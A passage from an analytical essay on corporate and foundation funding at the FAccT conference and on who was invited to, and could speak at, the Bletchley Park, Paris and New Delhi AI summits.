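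Much of the spending the conference could have cut helped people who could not otherwise attend. It spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants, and $80,000 on a diversity scholarship programme and a community keynote. These grants could give sponsors influence, since someone whose flight a company has paid for may hesitate to attack it. But FAccT pools the money and chooses the recipients itself, so a sponsor cannot reward its friends. The grants also bring in students and activists, who may be among the sponsors' harshest critics. The organisers are more exposed to sponsors' influence than the recipients are, because they have to replace the money if a sponsor leaves.

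*Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) reports on a 2025 online poll in which 128 people voted on short statements about the conference, many of them written by participants. Only 3% agreed that FAccT should reduce its reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, while 72% disagreed. 34% favoured refusing sponsorship from big corporations, and 43% were against it.

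At the 2025 town hall, by contrast, a member who raised concerns about corporate funding got a standing ovation. People who disagreed may have preferred not to say so in public, or the audience may have been applauding the member for raising a difficult subject. The poll was anonymous, but its participants were self-selected and made up about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel. Dudy and colleagues acknowledge that Google provided computing resources for their work.

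### Who speaks, and about what

Sponsors can't buy a place on the programme. According to an attendee's post reproduced by Lightnews, organisers told the same town hall that a past sponsor had wanted to fund a best paper award and pick the winner, and that FAccT had refused. The post is thin evidence, but it fits the published rules.

Company employees do get prominent roles by other means. Kristian Lum, one of the four keynote speakers ACM named for 2025, worked at Google DeepMind, a sponsor. Microsoft's *FAccT 2024* announced that the company was supporting that year's conference and that one of its researchers, Alexandra Olteanu, was a programme chair. Lum and Olteanu are established researchers in the field, and there is no sign that money got them these roles. Still, a small charity could not easily spare an employee for months of unpaid organising. Both sponsorship chairs FAccT lists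 for 2026 work at universities, so at least the 2021 arrangement has ended.

The most sustained criticism of corporate influence at the conference is by Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, which FAccT itself published. They argue that companies use FAccT to certify their commitment to ethics, and that the conference favours technical papers about data and models over testimony from people whom algorithms have harmed. They want a public registry of research funding and a much larger share of activists among participants, perhaps a majority.

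Their main example is a paper from the 2021 programme about Pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants. A team led by Christo Wilson at Northeastern University audited the software and found that it met the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of that of the group with the highest rate. If half of the men pass, for example, at least 40% of the women should.

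Pymetrics funded the audit, limited its scope, and employed four of the paper's eight authors, including its chief executive. Wilson was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. The paper disclosed the funding and the limits, and stated that the company had not altered the methods or results. Young and colleagues accept that a different arrangement might have produced the same findings, but they doubt anyone would have submitted the paper if it had contradicted the company's claims. Young and colleagues disclose a social tie to the founder of one of Pymetrics' competitors.

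Anonymous review usually protects against favouritism, but here it probably made matters worse by hiding from reviewers that some authors worked for Pymetrics. FAccT's rules on sponsors would not have helped, because Pymetrics was not a sponsor that year. In 2022 the conference began asking authors for more detailed funding disclosures.

Young and colleagues add that Pymetrics later used the paper's acceptance to market its product as "independently audited". But the company post they cite is dated May 2020, many months before the 2021 conference. If that date is right, Pymetrics was already advertising the audit without relying on the paper's acceptance at FAccT.

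The case shows how a company can help to shape a paper about its own product, but not that sponsorship changes the programme as a whole. Young and colleagues do not try to measure that wider effect, as they might by comparing FAccT with a similar conference that takes no company money. They rely partly on evidence from medicine, which is much better. Reviews of drug trials have repeatedly found the bias towards sponsors that Goldman noted in cancer research. This bias often comes from selective publication and interpretation rather than bad methods. Two studies of annual medical meetings found that every industry-sponsored contribution was favourable to its sponsor.

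FAccT still accepts work by critics of the industry, such as *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which the Dublin research group AIAL presented there in 2026. Researchers may also decide not to write papers that would offend a company, because they need its data or hope to work there one day, but those decisions are harder to detect. Young and colleagues quote an anonymous survey of 60 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers, which included a complaint that some questions are difficult to ask inside companies. Gebru's departure from Google supports that complaint, but it is evidence of an employer's power, which is much greater than a conference sponsor's.

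Young and colleagues describe a Facebook reception at the 2020 conference in Barcelona, held in a restaurant that resembled a wine cave. Google's AI ethics team also rented a flower shop for a fair of home-made magazines, whose exhibitors included a group campaigning against police surveillance. Young and colleagues consider the fair the conference's most successful event for activists, though they think it also made Google look more radical. Most of the community social events that FAccT listed for 2026 were in bars and restaurants, and FAccT named no large technology company as a host.

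### Counting company-funded academics

Company money also reaches conferences through the researchers who attend them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla tried to measure this by looking at the CVs of 135 computer science professors working on AI at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could determine the funding of 83, of whom 48 (58%) had received a grant, fellowship or similar support from at least one of 14 large technology companies.

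The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 52 unknown cases had company funding, to 74%, if all of them had. Professors at four leading universities near large technology firms are also unlikely to be typical of academics elsewhere.

Among 33 professors who worked on AI ethics, the share with direct funding was again 58%. It rose to 97%, or 32 of the 33, when the Abdallas included other ties, such as internships, sabbaticals and joint appointments. The higher figure covers any past or present tie, so a summer internship years ago counts much the same as a current grant, and most of these professors may have no reason to please a company today.

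The Abdallas compare these ties with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. Tobacco companies paid for honest work on other causes of cancer, such as heredity, and their lawyers then cited it to make the link with smoking look uncertain. A technology company could similarly fund useful research on making its models less biased, which could leave less research on whether anyone should use the models at all.

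The comparison has weaknesses, though. Tobacco companies were hiding one well-established harm from a product with few benefits, whereas AI has many uses and researchers disagree about which of its harms are most serious. Engineering departments have long taken money from the industries that employ their graduates, and some of the research needs computing power that universities can't afford. The figures record who received money but don't measure whether it changed their conclusions. The medical studies are more informative because they compare the findings of funded and unfunded researchers.

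### Foundations as sponsors

Barocas and Hildebrandt apply their list of risks to every sponsor, including foundations. Many foundations spend fortunes made in the technology industry, some have their donors on the board, and their endowments may hold shares in the companies that a conference wants to avoid. A foundation can influence which questions researchers ask, just as a company can. FAccT would also compete for this money with charities, which have fewer other sources of funding.

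The obvious example in AI safety is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long been one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI, including conferences, workshops and training programmes. Its funding therefore affects who can afford to travel to meetings and which organisations exist to hold them.

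Policy fellowships have been more controversial. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would draw officials' attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, and toward speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that strict licensing rules would benefit established companies. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to the president of one such company, Anthropic.

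Horizon and its funder, Open Philanthropy, replied, in essence, that Horizon chose the fellows and Open Philanthropy did not direct their work. The offices hosting the fellows could also ignore their advice. Congress had few people who understood AI, and it did not pay enough to attract many more. Two months later, Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and others had also helped to pay for congressional AI fellowships, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

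The reply addresses direct control better than selection, because a funder that supports people already worried about catastrophe does not need to tell them what to say. The same is true of a foundation that supports people worried about discrimination, and it would be wrong to assume that either has bought its grantees' opinions. Dependence on a single funder is a more specific problem. Barocas and Hildebrandt proposed that no sponsor should provide more than 20% of FAccT's sponsorship, a limit that its four largest sponsors in 2022 exceeded by about half a percentage point. Many AI safety organisations have depended on Open Philanthropy for far more than 20% of their funding, so they would have had good reason to avoid a public quarrel with it.

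### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI brings companies, academics and civil society together to agree on good practice. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and companies have provided much of its money. Most of its members are non-profit organisations, so its membership looks well balanced.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation that also had a member in the EU's expert group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. In its letter, it complained that civil society had an ever smaller role. It had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to recommend because its members included companies that sold the technology.

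Access Now accepted technology companies' sponsorship for RightsCon, its own conference, so it was not objecting to company money in general. It set the agenda at RightsCon but was only one of about a hundred members of the Partnership. The Partnership did later get some companies to support its guidelines on AI-generated media, with OpenAI, Adobe and TikTok among the first in 2023. But the guidelines were voluntary, and labelling synthetic images is much easier for a company to accept than giving up a product.

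### Whether disclosure or mixed funding restores trust

FAccT's safeguards might make the conference more independent without making outsiders trust it more. Most experiments on trust in funded research have been about medicine and food. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 of the 503 contacted replied. They randomly varied how rigorous the trials were and whether the summary listed a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency) or no funder.

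Doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but their judgement also depended on who had funded the trial. The odds that they would rate a trial as more rigorous were 37% lower when the summary disclosed company funding than when it named no funder. The odds that they would be more willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high for company-funded trials as for government-funded ones. The effect was similar for rigorous and weak trials. Jeffrey Drazen, the journal's editor, objected that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data. The doctors' suspicion was reasonable as a general rule, given the record of company-funded trials, but it could also lead them to neglect a good drug.

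Disclosure therefore lowered trust in this experiment, so a conference that publishes its sponsors' names should not expect people to trust it more. Disclosure is still useful, because people can't take a conflict of interest into account unless they know about it.

In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017), John Besley and colleagues varied the partners in hypothetical health research. When the partners included a company, people thought worse of the partnership and were less willing to accept its research as a legitimate source of knowledge. In *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence on the Perceived Procedural Fairness of Risk-Related Research* (2019), Besley and colleagues tested whether safeguards could help. In the first of its two experiments, 1,263 people read about a planned study of the health risks of trans fats. The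 researchers varied whether the partners included a company, a university and a non-governmental organisation, and which safeguard was used: keeping the university's scientists at arm's length from the other partners, appointing an independent advisory board, or making all the data public. Participants rated how fair they expected the research to be, including whether the scientists would listen to a range of views.

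People saw the project as substantially less fair when a company was among the partners, and a single safeguard did little to offset this. In the second experiment, with 1,076 people, Besley and colleagues combined up to three safeguards and found little benefit in using more of them. Adding respectable partners or procedures did not cancel out the effect of the company's presence.

None of these experiments tested a conference or a pooled fund. People may judge a conference full of critics, the UN scientific panel's donors or exhibition fees at the New Delhi summit differently from a food company's research on fat. But FAccT's mixture of companies and foundations resembles Besley's mixed partnerships, and its ban on interference resembles his arm's-length rule. Going by his results, a sceptic who learned that Amazon and Luminate had each given $75,000 would probably be influenced more by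 Amazon's gift.

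## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023

The British government ran the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023 itself, so critics argued more about the guest list than about sponsors. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted the summit to deal with frontier AI, and his officials issued no open call for participants. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, published in late September, gave only a brief criterion for choosing them. Places would go to a few countries, companies, academics and civil society groups that had "already done thinking in this area".

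Much depended on what "this area" meant. The government wanted to focus on misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help with a biological attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and automation to existing international bodies and national governments. A union that had spent years studying software that manages workers had certainly thought about AI, but perhaps not about either of those risks. Collins and Evans leave open which fields count as relevant, and the government decided this for the summit when it set the agenda.

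Sebastián Lehuedé, a Cambridge researcher writing on a London School of Economics blog, concluded that representation was "never a goal" of the summit. He described a working-class district of Santiago, Chile, where residents were fighting a planned Google data centre that they expected to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. Nobody in his Chilean research group studied rogue robots, while almost half the members studied AI's effects on the environment.

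One of the eight small roundtable discussions on the summit's first day covered crime, elections and inequality, although Lehuedé had expected the summit to discuss only misuse and loss of control. The broader agenda made the criterion harder to defend, because many organisations with no view on rogue AI had already thought a lot about those subjects.

### Choosing about 100 people

Matt Clifford, one of the two representatives Sunak appointed to prepare the summit, ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reported his plan to split places between cabinet ministers, chief executives of top AI companies, academics and civil society representatives. Many start-ups and investors had asked to come, but Bletchley Park is a small venue and Clifford wanted a focused discussion. He said he would admit only companies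 "building the most powerful models", so that others could scrutinise them properly.

For weeks the public learned little more. On 23 October Byline Times complained in *Outside the system* (2023) that there was no guest list, no exact agenda and apparently no way to find out. UKTN (2023) suggested that diplomacy had complicated matters, since China's participation was controversial and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, was reluctant to attend. These difficulties may explain why the list of countries took so long, but not why the government could not name the universities.

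The government published a list of organisations on 31 October, the day before the summit, which was too late for anyone to argue that a missing guest should be invited. It was slower to name individuals. In November, a minister, Saqib Bhatti, answered a parliamentary question about the attendance list by pointing to the list of organisations. In January 2024, he told another questioner that a more detailed list would follow "in due course" and that the government was following data protection procedures in the meantime (Bhatti, 2024, *AI Safety Summit*).

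### Organisations, people and speaking time

There are 120 entries on the official list, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which does not count Britain as host.

| Category | Organisations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 38% |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | 33% |
| Governments | 27 | 23% |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 6% |

Industry had a third of the entries, more than the quarter it would have had in an even four-way split. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* found that 20 of the 40 industry and related organisations had their headquarters in the United States. It classed 34 as technology companies, of which 18 were large established firms and 16 were start-ups or fast-growing younger firms. The other six included trade bodies.

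Clifford's rule about the most powerful models had evidently loosened by then. The list includes Helsing, a German defence start-up, and Darktrace, a British cybersecurity firm, neither of which was competing with OpenAI. Start-ups that were left out had some reason to feel aggrieved. Victor Botev of Iris.ai, a start-up in Oslo, told The Next Web (2023) that smaller firms and open-source developers went unheard. He was only partly right, because Hugging Face, Mistral and EleutherAI, all known for openly available models, were on the list.

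The largest category is the least informative because it mixes different kinds of organisation. At least 17 of its 46 entries are universities or parts of universities, including three from Oxford. Another entry is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder that Clifford chaired. The category also includes Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that is itself listed under industry. Without the universities, academies, public bodies and research institutes, about 18 civil society organisations and think tanks remain, or 15% of the whole list. That is close to their share of the EU's expert group and below their share of the American Homeland Security board.

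Of those 18, seven mainly worked on catastrophic risks from AI or funded such work, and about as many worked on rights and present harms, so the government had not filled these seats only with people who shared its worries. The geographical spread was much narrower, with only six of the 46 academic and civil society entries from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

These figures don't show how many people from each group attended. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) put attendance at about 150 representatives. If each of the 120 organisations sent one person, about 30 people are left over, and the list doesn't show who sent them. Industry's share of attendees could then have been anywhere from 27%, if none of the 30 came from companies, to 47%, if all of them did. The list also records who had confirmed, which may differ from who came. Chile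 signed the summit's declaration but is not on the list, while New Zealand is on the list but did not sign.

Speaking time is harder still to measure, because the roundtables were held behind closed doors. One clue is who chaired them, since a chair can decide whom to call on and which points to emphasise. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), four of the eight chairs were ministers or officials, four came from universities, research institutes or non-profit organisations, and none worked for an AI company.

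The second day had a separate invitation list with nine AI developers, as Clifford told MPs a week later in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Seven of the developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added the French start-up Mistral, partly to have a voice for open-source models, and Elon Musk's xAI. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry, also attended. In her speech, which she published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she told government leaders and company executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room".

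Civil society had many more seats in the general discussion than in the session where companies and governments agreed on safety testing. Counting the 120 organisations doesn't show this difference, which is probably a better reason to complain than anything about the list itself.

### Were the critics excluded?

On 30 October, the Monday before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main federation of unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Other signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

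The letter, which the TUC printed in full, described the summit as a "closed door event". It argued that the agenda focused too much on remote existential risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules, while people were losing their jobs because of an algorithm or being denied loans because of where they lived. It also mentioned biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and large technology companies squeezing out artists and small businesses. The signatories wanted the communities most exposed to such harms to have an "equal seat at the table".

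The letter called affected workers and communities "marginalised" and the involvement of civil society organisations "selective and limited", but it did not accuse the government of excluding civil society. The press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, went further. In it, Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data said the letter highlighted "the exclusion of civil society", and Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said the government had excluded people experiencing harms and "other critical expert and activist voices".

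The guest list, published a day later, does not support the claim that the government shut out critics in general. It included the AI Now Institute; the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI; and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that has pressed for stronger regulation. Two of the invited organisations, AI Now and Mozilla, had signed the open letter.

"Excluded" is accurate for organised workers. No trade union is among the 120 entries, although the TUC's unions had 5.5 million members and the international federations that signed the letter represented tens of millions more. The list also has no organisation that mainly represents artists or consumers. It does include techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, so the government cannot have been avoiding interest groups as such. The letter's own words, "selective and limited",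 were a fair description.

Some attendees published a separate statement. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* attributed it to 11 organisations and reported that one in ten participants were dissatisfied. The version in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* has 12 signatories: seven organisations and five individuals listed with their affiliations. The individuals included Deborah Raji, who had also attended Schumer's first Senate forum, and Chinasa Okolo, who later co-wrote the study of the Global Majority's part in AI governance.

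The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws on AI and write new ones where necessary, including requirements for independent testing and ways for people to obtain redress. They argued that voluntary measures had not worked and that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". They described action on today's problems as groundwork for dealing with future risks. They warned that they could not speak for all the communities that AI affected, because the government had invited so few civil society groups.

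One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who appeared before MPs with Clifford, had said that the split between people worried about present harms and people worried about existential risk was "massively oversold", and the think tank's signature lends him some support. But the unions also objected to who got to speak for workers, and the signature does not address that objection.

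The critics who attended were able to raise their concerns. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, another signatory, chaired the roundtable on risks to society. Its published summary urged governments to include ordinary citizens, among them young people, on bodies such as advisory boards. Clifford told MPs that a government team had shown participants a language model giving less ambitious advice when given cues that the user was working class. According to the chair's summary, participants wanted governments to tackle current harms as urgently as risks at the frontier.

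Most of the summit's firm results did not address the critics' concerns. The companies' testing agreement concerned the most extreme risks, particularly those to national security. Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa, but nothing comparable on, for example, dismissal by algorithm. Attending the summit gave critics a chance to influence the discussion, but there is little sign that it changed what the companies promised.

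### The case for the summit

Clifford defended the summit partly by pointing to how quickly AI was developing. GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. He wanted governments to agree on the risks and on some form of testing before their release.

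He listed four main results. All 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with each country nominating experts to advise on it. The nine developers agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release. South Korea and France would host further summits, giving governments a deadline for showing progress. Clifford said in the summer he would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

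Inviting China was a political risk for Sunak, and it seems to have been worthwhile. China's representative took part on the first day and in a meeting of ministers on the second, while Sunak chaired a parallel session for "like-minded" countries and the companies. China was not part of the testing agreement. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had never planned to include it, because the testing would be intrusive and depend on long-standing security cooperation. Some press reports had presented China's absence from the agreement as a refusal.

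He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers abroad and Western ones had none in China. This was oversimplified even then, since Alibaba, one of the guests, had released models that anyone in the world could download. But inviting China to only some of the sessions did allow it to sign the declaration without gaining access to Western security work.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He thought that rules could not be called global unless China signed them, and that excluding China would not slow its development of AI. He said that "of course" not all the right people had been there, but he found a wide range of expert views and a better balance of men and women than at most technology events. He believed that without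 Bletchley there would have been no summit at all, rather than a better one. Martin was a guest and his school was on the guest list, so he was hardly neutral, but he also warned that countries such as Nigeria and Brazil would not tolerate a mainly Anglo-American conversation for long.

Critics sometimes underestimated the case for including companies. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an academic commentary, partly blamed American technology companies for shifting public debate towards catastrophe, but called their involvement a boon because rules were unlikely to work without their leaders' support. It suggested that larger summits might combine open discussions with closed negotiations, as the UN's climate conferences do.

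It was less clear whether the companies would keep their promises. Clifford acknowledged to MPs that the developers could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Kak said the agreement would remain fragile until lawmakers put it into national law. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to models before release. By the end of that year, however, the institute had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

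Some critics have since judged that Bletchley came closest of the summits in the series to concrete commitments. This is decent evidence for keeping the agenda short and holding a small session with the companies whose conduct was at issue, but much weaker evidence for leaving out the unions. Five union representatives would have made a gathering of 150 people about 3% larger, and they need not have attended the session on security testing. Lack of time is only a partial excuse, since the government announced the summit in June, nearly five months ahead, and the European Commission's minimum for an open call is four weeks. A short call for ten or twenty of the seats would have been extra work for busy officials, but it looks feasible.

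### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

The government had other ways to hear from people who were not invited to the summit. It held or supported 24 events beforehand, including official ones with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute. Its summary of these events, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), covers jobs, discrimination, deepfakes and the power of large technology companies. The government had promised that the official workshops would feed directly into its planning. But the Royal Society's took place on 25 October, a week before the summit and after the programme had been published, so it probably came too late to change much.

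The AI Fringe was a separate series of public events from 30 October to 3 November, with its main stage at the British Library in London. AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023) described it as completely independent of the summit and open to all communities, including those historically underrepresented in such discussions. Its 24 partners included Google DeepMind, Barclays and the law firm Clifford Chance, and about ten of them were also on the Bletchley list.

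The AI Fringe later published a paper with separate chapters from academia, civil society, industry and the public. The civil society chapter called for new laws and said there was strong evidence that voluntary codes did not make companies put safety first. The industry chapter called for government support for innovation, but it also argued that debate tended to focus on exceptional future scenarios and neglect AI's everyday effects. On this point at least, the businesses at the Fringe agreed with many of the open letter's signatories.

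The members of the public were the 11 people on the People's Panel on AI, who came from across the country and whom the organisers described as a representative group. Connected by Data ran the panel, and a specialist firm, Hopkins Van Mil, facilitated the discussions. Over four days the members went to selected Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried out generative AI tools and deliberated. Most knew little about AI at the start of the week.

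They made seven recommendations:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the Global South.
2. A British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions, informed by roundtables of scientists, companies and civil society.
3. A campaign to raise awareness of AI's risks and benefits in schools, homes, workplaces and communities.
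4. Training to help people through changes at work, perhaps with money from employers.
5. A continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when something went wrong.

The sixth is too vague to act on, and the first does not specify how citizens would join a global body or what powers that body would have. The flight recorder is more useful. An engineer could start designing one, and it is meant to reconcile companies' wish to protect their intellectual property with the public's interest in knowing why a system failed. The panel also wanted binding regulation, and one member asked how anyone could regulate without "repercussions".

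Eleven people cannot statistically represent a country of 67 million, and the organisers acknowledged that no one group could speak for the whole public. Connected by Data also had a stake in the result, since it campaigns for communities to have more say over AI and had helped to coordinate the open letter. It chose much of what the panel heard, so the recommendations about citizens' involvement are not very independent evidence of what the public wants. The members' concern about jobs is harder to attribute to the organisers' influence, because it had also come up at the government's own events.

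The panel showed that people with no technical background could produce at least one workable proposal in less than a week. The panel's members did not get to present it to the ministers and company chiefs at Bletchley Park. Connected by Data published the recommendations in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) on 3 November, the day after the summit ended.

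## The open summits of Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

The AI summits stayed small in Seoul in May 2024, then grew rapidly in Paris in February 2025 and again in New Delhi a year later. Far more people could attend and speak than at Bletchley Park, but most could not get into the leaders' sessions.

| | Bletchley Park 2023 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | About 150 | 1,000–1,500 | About 600,000 (official count) |
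| Access | Invitation | Invitation, plus separate side events | Registration, but invitation on the leaders' day |
| Countries and organisations backing the declaration | 29 | 61 | 91 |
| United States among them | Yes | No | Yes |

### Paris and its side events

France prepared its summit more openly than Britain had. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions. More than 800 people from companies, research and non-governmental organisations took part in contact groups, which met regularly from the summer of 2024. The summit's five themes included the future of work, one of the concerns in the open letter about Bletchley. According to PAIRS, a symposium on participatory AI held alongside the summit, a consultation before the summit gathered the views of more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts.

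*France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli of the American think tank CSIS, puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Jade Pillaudin, a journalist who covered the summit's cultural side, reported about 1,500 guests at the Grand Palais, the main venue. A forum for all the guests took place on 10 February, and the heads of state and government held their plenary the next day. There were also about 100 side events. Caroli writes that everyone except the companies and investors seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

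Five days before the forum, civil society groups still did not know which of them France would invite or what those guests would be allowed to do, according to an appeal published by Renaissance Numérique, *Global AI governance* (2025). Afterwards, Access Now's *AI Action Summit* said that few civil society organisations had been at the official event, especially from the Global Majority, and that France had given priority to speakers from technology companies. Access Now attended but gave no figures, so this is an informed impression.

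Amba Kak, who had also been at Bletchley, went to Paris as a delegate with Sarah Myers West, her co-director at the AI Now Institute. They had a different complaint, writing that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race in closed conversations outside the summit. If they were right, more seats for charities at the Grand Palais would not have made much difference.

Like the rights groups, people worried about extreme risks were unhappy. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the declaration weak and said it did not address security threats (Euronews, 2025). Caroli reports that many organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed. President Macron mostly wanted to talk about adoption and investment, and France announced more than €109 billion of investment in AI. Opening the summit to more people had not moved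 its agenda towards either group's concerns.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. Caroli writes that the Americans reportedly disliked its references to multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, while Britain wanted more clarity on global governance and national security. She also thinks the larger number of participants made consensus much harder, but these objections have little to do with numbers, and the two governments might have refused the same text at a meeting of 28 countries.

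### Four ways into New Delhi

India offered several kinds of access, and each let people do different things. The broadest was open to anyone who registered through an app or by scanning a code at the gate, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit*. More than 300,000 people had registered when the organisers paused sign-ups, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why*. Most visitors to the exhibition in the first days were under 30.

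The official total of 600,000 attendees is about twice the number of registrations. Officials may well have counted people again if they returned on another day. But even 200,000 different people would have been more than a hundred times the attendance in Paris. NeGD also reports over 900,000 views of the online broadcasts, many of which may have come from repeat viewers.

IndiaAI, the government programme behind the New Delhi summit, let organisations apply to run sessions. Its *Call for Proposals*, open from 15 October to 15 November 2025, allowed one proposal each from companies, universities, charities, public bodies and industry associations anywhere in the world. IndiaAI judged proposals on their fit with the summit's seven themes, the organiser's reputation and experience of similar events, the proposed speakers and practical readiness. It provided only the room, so organisers had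 to pay for travel and everything else. These conditions favour established organisations with money. IndiaAI also kept "sole discretion" over the final programme and could drop a session after confirming it.

So IndiaAI chose the sessions, and the people who ran them generally chose the speakers. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported over 500 sessions and more than 3,250 speakers and panellists. Checking each speaker's expertise for ten minutes would have taken one official about 540 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. The host of a programme that size has to trust the organisers' judgement or rely on reputation.

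*India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) analysed 793 public events on the programme. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and companies and industry associations another 35%. Apar Gupta, who founded the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, did not explain how he classified events with several organisers. If the two groups do not overlap, about 200 events were left for everyone else, which is a minority of the programme but far more than the eight roundtables on Bletchley's first day.

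Companies could also buy floor space at the exhibition. Storyboard18, an Indian business publication, reported a price of 20,000 rupees per square metre, citing unnamed sources. At that price, a 20-square-metre stand would have cost 400,000 rupees (roughly $4,400) before equipment or staff. An independent game developer called the cost prohibitive for small studios.

A later disclosure makes the price more believable. *RTI reveals Rs 67 crore earned from India AI Impact Expo 2026* (Upadhyay, 2026) cites a reply to an information request showing that the organisers earned about 670 million rupees from exhibition space. At 20,000 rupees per square metre, that would pay for 33,500 square metres, just under half of the exhibition's reported area. Some of the rest must have been aisles, and the government may have given some exhibitors a discount.

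The organisers allotted this space first come, first served, which favours prompt applicants but does not check their claims about their products. Staff at Galgotias University apparently presented a commercially available Chinese robot dog as their own creation. *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials asked the university to leave once this came out.

The most restricted level was the leaders' day, 19 February, with a plenary for heads of state and government and a roundtable for chief executives. Registering or renting a stand did not give access to either meeting. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* announced that more than 20 heads of state and government and about 60 ministers and vice-ministers would take part in the summit.

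### How good is the evidence for the complaints?

The complaint about the leaders' day has the best support, because the government itself announced the restrictions. Panda (2026), in *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19*, quotes S. Krishnan, the technology ministry's top official, who limited access to invited dignitaries, official delegates and accredited media. He cited security, which is understandable with so many leaders in one building. To compensate, the organisers kept the exhibition open for an extra day.

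But the instructions were confusing. *India AI Impact Summit Day 4 to be invite-only* (Gaurav, 2026) reported that the organisers' advisory suggested participants could visit the exhibition after the opening ceremony, although Krishnan had closed it. The Tribune reported that delegates also had to leave the convention area by 4.30 pm the day before, because the prime minister was giving a dinner there. Several exhibitors and attendees told Nolan about similar problems on the first day, when organisers cleared the exhibition around midday for the prime minister's visit and kept the gates shut until about 6 pm. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, apologised for the first day's problems.

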